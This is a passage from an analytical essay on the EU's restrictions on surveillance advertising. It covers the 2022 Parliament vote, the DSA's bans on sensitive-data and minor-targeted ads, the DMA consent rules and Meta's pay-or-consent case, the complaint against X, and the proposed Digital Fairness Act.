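Campaigners also pointed to the share of advertisers' spending that intermediaries keep. The Panoptykon Foundation put it at 35% to 70%, without naming the research behind the range. It also cited a 2016 *Guardian* finding that in some cases only 30p of each pound spent on ads reached the publisher, which may explain the upper end. In announcing Iwańska's report, Panoptykon had written that publishers hand over up to 70% of their "profits", which is wrong if the figure refers to advertisers' spending. The Norwegian Consumer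 Council cites a more representative estimate from a 2020 industry study, in which publishers received about half of the money and 15% was unaccounted for.

These shares show that the system is expensive, but not what tracking is worth. Suppose an advertiser pays €1 for a surveillance ad and the publisher receives 50 cents. If the publisher could sell the same space directly to the advertiser as a contextual ad, it would earn more at any price above 50 cents. If it sold the contextual ad through the same exchange, with the same fees, the ad would have to sell for €1 for the publisher to earn the same 50 cents. A ban on tracking would therefore save publishers money on fees only if it also removed some of the companies that charge them, which Iwańska expected it to do.

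The campaign's evidence on small firms was mostly opinion. EDRi's *Don't let Big Tech fool you* cites a YouGov survey for Amnesty International and Global Witness of 617 leaders of small and medium-sized firms in France and Germany. Three quarters thought tracking ads undermined privacy and other human rights, and more than two thirds felt they had no choice but to advertise with Google and Facebook because of the companies' dominance. These results weaken the platforms' claim to speak for small business, but firms can dislike the platforms and still depend on them. The survey cannot show what these firms would have paid to win customers after a ban, and the later evidence from Meta suggests they would have paid more.

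A ban would therefore probably have raised costs for many small advertisers, at least at first. Its effect on publishers is much harder to predict, and the campaign did not have enough evidence for its claim that they would be better off. Whether a ban would be justified also depends on how much surveillance advertising harms users.

### The vote of January 2022

The argument about small firms won support in Brussels. In December 2021 the committee agreed on a text without a ban. Iwańska told TechCrunch that the text was "very weak" and attributed this to the big technology companies' lobbying on behalf of small firms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU's push to ban surveillance ads* (2022) counted 613 meetings with lobbyists about the DSA in MEPs' published logs. Google had 23 of them, Facebook 16, Amazon 15 and Microsoft 12. Many MEPs did not publish their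 meetings, so the real numbers were higher. Parliamentary sources told the group, which campaigns against corporate influence, that lobbying was the main reason the ban failed. However, the counts show only who had access, and some MEPs may simply have found the economic argument convincing.

MEPs voted on the amendments on 19 January and learned the results the next morning. They rejected an amendment from the far left that would have banned targeted advertising outright, as Meyer (2022) reported in *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information*. They passed a narrower amendment, backed by the Tracking-Free Ads Coalition, that prohibited platforms from using sensitive data to target ads at adults and from using any personal data to target minors.

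Other changes dealt with consent. MEPs voted to ban "dark patterns", designs that push people towards agreeing, and required platforms to make refusing as easy as accepting. They also voted, by 329 to 303 with 60 abstentions, to guarantee people who refused tracking a fair way to use the platform. A further amendment would have stopped companies from asking for consent once a user had objected automatically, for example through a browser setting. IAB Europe (2022) protested that websites with legitimate reasons to ask would no longer be able to. In its September letter, Panoptykon had similarly called for consent settings that people could control outside the platform.

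The text Parliament adopted did not include the general ban on inferred data. According to EDRi's *The EU Parliament takes strong stance against surveillance ads* (2022), it covered inferences about minors and about adults' sensitive traits. It would have applied to many of the health guesses behind Joanna's ads, but a platform could still have inferred that an adult was lonely or short of money and sold access to them on that basis. MEPs also rejected another demand in Panoptykon's letter, to let users choose an outside recommender system. Iwańska said in EDRi's *European Parliament approves rights-respecting DSA* (2022) that this was bad news for European companies too, because they could have built the alternatives.

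On 20 January the Parliament adopted the whole text by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, as Rogal (2022) reported in *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*. This text became the Parliament's position for negotiations with the national governments.

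## What did the EU restrict, and how far do the restrictions reach?

The DSA that came out of those negotiations bans surveillance ads on online platforms if they rely on sensitive data or are aimed at minors. The DMA adds a consent rule for the largest companies. If an adult has clicked "agree", a platform can still sell advertisers access to her because she seems rich, recently moved house or likes cruises.

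### What the adopted rules prohibit

Article 26(3) of the DSA prohibits online platforms from showing users ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material supplied by its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network, video site or marketplace. It uses the GDPR's definitions of profiling and sensitive data. The GDPR allows a company to use someone's health data for advertising if that person explicitly agrees, but Article 26(3) prohibits ads based on profiling with such data even if the user agrees. For this reason, two Dutch legal scholars, Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), consider the ban stricter than earlier law in *The EU Digital Services Act*.

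Article 28(2) protects minors and covers all personal data, including harmless facts such as a liking for football. It applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, which Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius take to mean anyone under 18. Parents cannot waive the ban on a child's behalf. Both articles have applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024, and began applying to the very largest some months earlier.

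Article 5(2) of the DMA bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from outside companies unless the user consents. The gatekeeper also needs consent to sell ads using data about people's visits to other companies' sites that rely on its services. It must offer the user a specific choice and, if the user refuses, wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the result as a limit on using personal data for targeted advertising without consent. The rule therefore depends on the kind of choice that Szymielewicz thinks people are rarely able to make.

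The DSA may also contain a broader right that has attracted less attention. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not use profiling. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the software that selects ads is also a recommender system. If they are right, anyone on these platforms can demand ads without profiling, but only people who change the setting benefit.

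### One patient on two websites

A hypothetical 50-year-old man has psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. He belongs to a psoriasis group on a large social network, buys medicated cream from an online pharmacy and reads a newspaper's website. He has consented to tracking everywhere and has given explicit consent to the use of his health data whenever a company asked for it.

| Why he sees an ad for a new cream | Social network | Newspaper's site |
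|---|---|---|
| The page is about psoriasis | Lawful | Lawful |
| The company inferred his illness from what he reads | Banned | Lawful |
| The pharmacy passed on his purchase | Banned | Disputed if an ad network places the ad |
| He wrote "I have psoriasis" in his profile | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| He is fifty and lives in Lyon | Lawful | Lawful |

Contextual advertising, in the first row, can also do harm. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of ads for weight-loss pills beside an article about eating disorders.

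The inference and the purchase both count as sensitive data because the EU Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that recording visits to websites or apps on sensitive subjects can amount to processing sensitive data. In 2024 it ruled that an online shop processes health data when it records a customer's order for a medicine.

A platform that only repeats his own statement has arguably not evaluated anything about him, and so has not profiled him. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the same point with the example of a man who declares that he is gay. The GDPR still requires his explicit consent, but the DSA's absolute ban may not apply. The campaigners' January 2022 proposal was stricter here, because he had not written the statement for advertisers to use.

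The newspaper writes its own articles, so it is not an online platform, and a minor feature such as a comment section does not make it one under the DSA. But an outside ad network often fills its advertising space. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that an ad network is a platform, and that the space it fills on someone else's page counts as part of its own interface. On their reading, Article 26(3) would also bind the network on the newspaper's site, so the ad based on the pharmacy purchase would be illegal there too. They acknowledge that the law is unclear and ask the Commission or the regulators to settle it. The answer matters a great deal because the open auctions that Szymielewicz and Iwańska described in 2019 take place largely on sites that are not platforms.

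### Small platforms, proxies and unknown ages

The DSA's bans exempt platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. But a platform's size is a poor guide to how revealing its data is. A forum for people with HIV might have ten employees and hold more sensitive information about its users than a general social network, yet only the GDPR would limit its advertising.

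The law is less clear on proxies. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a social network that records a user's frequent visits to a page of kosher recipes, which suggest that he is Jewish. If the network lets advertisers target "Jewish" users, it plainly breaks the law. If it offers only the category "recipes" and puts him in it because of the same visits, this is lawful on a narrow reading of Article 26(3), because the advertiser never selects anyone by religion, but illegal on a broad one, because the network still uses data that reveal his religion.

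They prefer the broad reading and have a good textual argument for it. According to the DSA's preamble, platforms should not use sensitive data for such ads, "including" by using categories based on those data. That word would be pointless if the article prohibited only targeting by category.

The broad reading would be difficult to enforce, however. Facebook and Google decided in 2021 to stop offering explicitly sensitive categories, so the remaining problem lies mostly in proxies and in the software that delivers the ads. To prove a violation in a case like Joanna's, a regulator would have to show which of her past actions the delivery system used to choose her health ads.

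Minors are difficult to protect from profiled ads because platforms often do not know their age. Under Article 28(3), platforms need not process extra personal data to find out. This is sensible, because a law meant to protect children's privacy would otherwise give companies a reason to collect more data about everyone. But a fourteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth may go on seeing profiled ads, unless other evidence makes her age reasonably certain. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that even a platform that knows a user is twelve could show her horse-related ads if she writes on her page that she likes horses, since it has not profiled her.

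### The data protection authorities' reading

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR in September 2025 and adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the ban on sensitive data applies even when a platform has a valid legal basis and meets one of the exceptions for such data under the GDPR. They also advise platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously.

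The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to the draft, more than half of them from companies and business associations. Respondents pointed out that a platform that cannot store a child's age cannot adjust the child's settings as the child grows up. In response, the final version accepts that other laws may justify storing the age.

In Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the lawyer Nils Rauer argued that ruling out explicit consent could block legitimate uses of data in specialised sectors. A patient, for instance, might welcome ads for trials of a new drug. But his objection applies more to the DSA than to the EDPB, because Article 26(3) contains no exception for consent.

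The advertising trade body IAB Europe (2025) proposed a narrower definition of sensitive data, which would cover data only if a company intends to infer a sensitive trait and does so. It worried that a broad definition would complicate ordinary work such as keeping brands away from unsuitable pages. But its test would also exempt a delivery system that sends psoriasis ads to psoriasis patients, as long as nobody meant to identify them. The test is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 Meta judgment, in which the court held that the GDPR's restriction on sensitive data applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain such information.

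IAB Europe had a stronger argument when it said that interpreting the DSA is mainly a job for the authorities that enforce it, which are the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinators. The EDPB's guidelines also do not bind the courts.

EDRi thought the draft did not go far enough. In its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), it asked the board to acknowledge that most profiling-based advertising and real-time bidding conflict with the GDPR's principles of collecting as little data as possible and using it only for a stated purpose. If EDRi is right, much of the advertising that the DSA does not restrict is already illegal under the GDPR, and Europe needs to enforce that law more than it needs another ban.

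### The complaint against X

In an early DSA complaint in 2024, several organisations told the Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people indirectly by sensitive traits. After the Commission asked the company for information, LinkedIn withdrew the option without waiting for a ruling.

Panoptykon joined a similar complaint against X, which nine organisations filed on 14 July 2025 with the Digital Services Coordinators of France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025). One of the nine, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, found the evidence by searching X's ad repository. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep this public database, which lists each ad with the main criteria used to target it.

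The joint statement, published as CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), gives these examples:

- The fashion company Shein targeted users who had engaged with keywords related to French politics.
- TotalEnergies excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to green politicians.
- McDonald's excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to its own trade union, to antidepressants or to suicide.
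- Brussels Signal, a media company with ties to right-wing parties, targeted users who had engaged with keywords related to far-right parties and politicians.

EDRi's own article describes the same people as "interested in" these subjects, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Someone who engages with posts about antidepressants may be a patient, but may also be a pharmacist or a journalist. X could argue that a keyword reveals nothing definite about anyone's health or politics. The Court of Justice has made that defence difficult by accepting that data can be sensitive even when they reveal a trait only indirectly. Excluding people from an ad's audience doesn't clearly avoid the restrictions either. A company may have a decent reason to keep its ads away from people who are reading about suicide, but X still has to sort its users by that behaviour to do so.

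In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking other parts of the DSA. It found, among other things, that X's ad repository was hard to use and left out important information, such as who had paid for an ad. The decision did not cover the targeting that the nine groups had complained about.

The repositories show what advertisers chose, which is how AI Forensics found the keywords, but not what the platform's delivery system learned about the people who saw the ads. Outsiders can therefore detect crude violations much more easily than the kind Joanna's case suggests.

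### Meta's choice between paying and tracking

The DMA has produced a clearer decision. In November 2023 Meta began offering EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a monthly fee for an ad-free version and agreeing to personalised ads. The Commission treats Meta's advertising business as a separate service from its social networks, so using Facebook data to target ads on Facebook counts as combining data across services and needs consent under Article 5(2).

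In April 2025 the Commission ruled that this choice broke the DMA and fined Meta €200 million. It found that Meta should have offered users who refused to let it combine their data an equivalent service that used less of it, rather than only a paid subscription. The fine covered March to November 2024. That November, Meta added a free option with "less personalised" ads, which relied mainly on what the user was looking at in the current session and on basic facts such as age, sex and location.

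The Commission kept pressing for changes, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta had agreed to offer users a new choice from January 2026. Users could share all their data and see fully personalised ads, or share less and see ads with more limited personalisation. The Commission and the EDPB have also worked on joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR, which were still a draft in May 2026, according to a letter from the board's chair (Talus, 2026).

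This goes further than anything Joanna could do with her settings in 2021, because refusing now limits the data Meta combines instead of removing a few labels. But Meta can still use all the data if the user agrees, and how many people agree will depend a good deal on how Meta presents the choice on the screen.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission returned to personalised advertising on 11 November 2026, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a consumer law for businesses of all kinds. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the proposal would in substance extend the DSA's two bans beyond online platforms. A newspaper could then probably no longer use the illness of the man with psoriasis to target ads at him, even with his explicit consent. Article 12 exempts only platforms that the DSA's bans already cover, so it would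 seem to apply to small platforms too.

Article 12 would do much less about proxies and unknown ages, because it uses the GDPR's definitions and the DSA's test of "reasonable certainty". It also lacks a general ban on ads that exploit people's weaknesses, although the European Commission's impact assessment had included one in its preferred option. The omission is odd, because the explanatory memorandum in the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) traces the proposal to a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

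Other parts of the proposal might cover some of these ads. A general ban on unfair practices would protect vulnerable consumers. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But for this protection to apply, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a person's judgement. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since tiredness, money trouble or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. An advertiser that reaches people when they are briefly lonely might well stay within the law.

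German critics wanted the Commission to go much further. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a limp law"), notes that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor or "shop like crazy", and calls for a ban on tracking and profiling for advertising. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Chance"), criticises the Commission for ignoring its own research. A 570-page study by the consultancy AWO had just traced most of the online advertising market's harms to its dependence on personal data, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* ("European tech regulation is failing on online advertising"). The abstract of the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*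 (2026) states that the DSA has not yet made clear whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

The industry thinks the proposal is unnecessary. In medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026) ("iab criticises the Digital Fairness Act"), IAB Austria asks the EU to enforce its existing laws first. It also warns that a company could respect limits based on "emotional distress" only by monitoring people's feelings, which would require data that the GDPR protects. The warning is fair for a badly written rule, but Article 12 contains no such limit. A ban could also avoid the problem by prohibiting companies from using guesses about distress, instead of requiring them to detect it.

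The DFA is only a proposal, and the Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on it. Two other proposals could change how far the existing bans reach. One is the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission put forward in September 2026. The DFA leaves age checks to that act. If platforms have to check ages, they will know that more of their users are minors, and Article 28(2) will protect more children without a change to its wording.

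The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, could narrow the DSA's restrictions. Under the proposal, information would count as personal data only for a company that could itself reasonably identify the person. The DSA's definition of profiling depends on personal data, so an advertising firm that held only an identifier might argue that it was not profiling anyone.

### Szymielewicz's view since 2022

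In her 2024 interview with Maximilian Henning, Szymielewicz called surveillance capitalism, the practice of making money from records of people's behaviour, "here to stay". She continued to oppose it. Panoptykon, under her leadership, signed the complaint against X in 2025, and in 2026 she told Polskie Radio that advertising helps make platforms worse for their users.

Her own research had meanwhile moved from ads to recommender systems, with the 2023 study of the posts that Facebook suggested to Joanna. The two are closely connected, since a platform funded by advertising earns more when people keep scrolling. On paper, the law gives users more control over recommendations than over ads. The EDPB says that the largest platforms should present the option of recommendations without profiling on equal terms, not nudge users away from it, and stop collecting data to profile people while they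 use it.

But users still have to find the option and choose it. Panoptykon's letter of September 2021 had asked for personalisation to be off until the user turned it on. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, while preparing the DFA the Commission considered having addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling off by default. It rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt companies' business models, and proposed an off switch instead.
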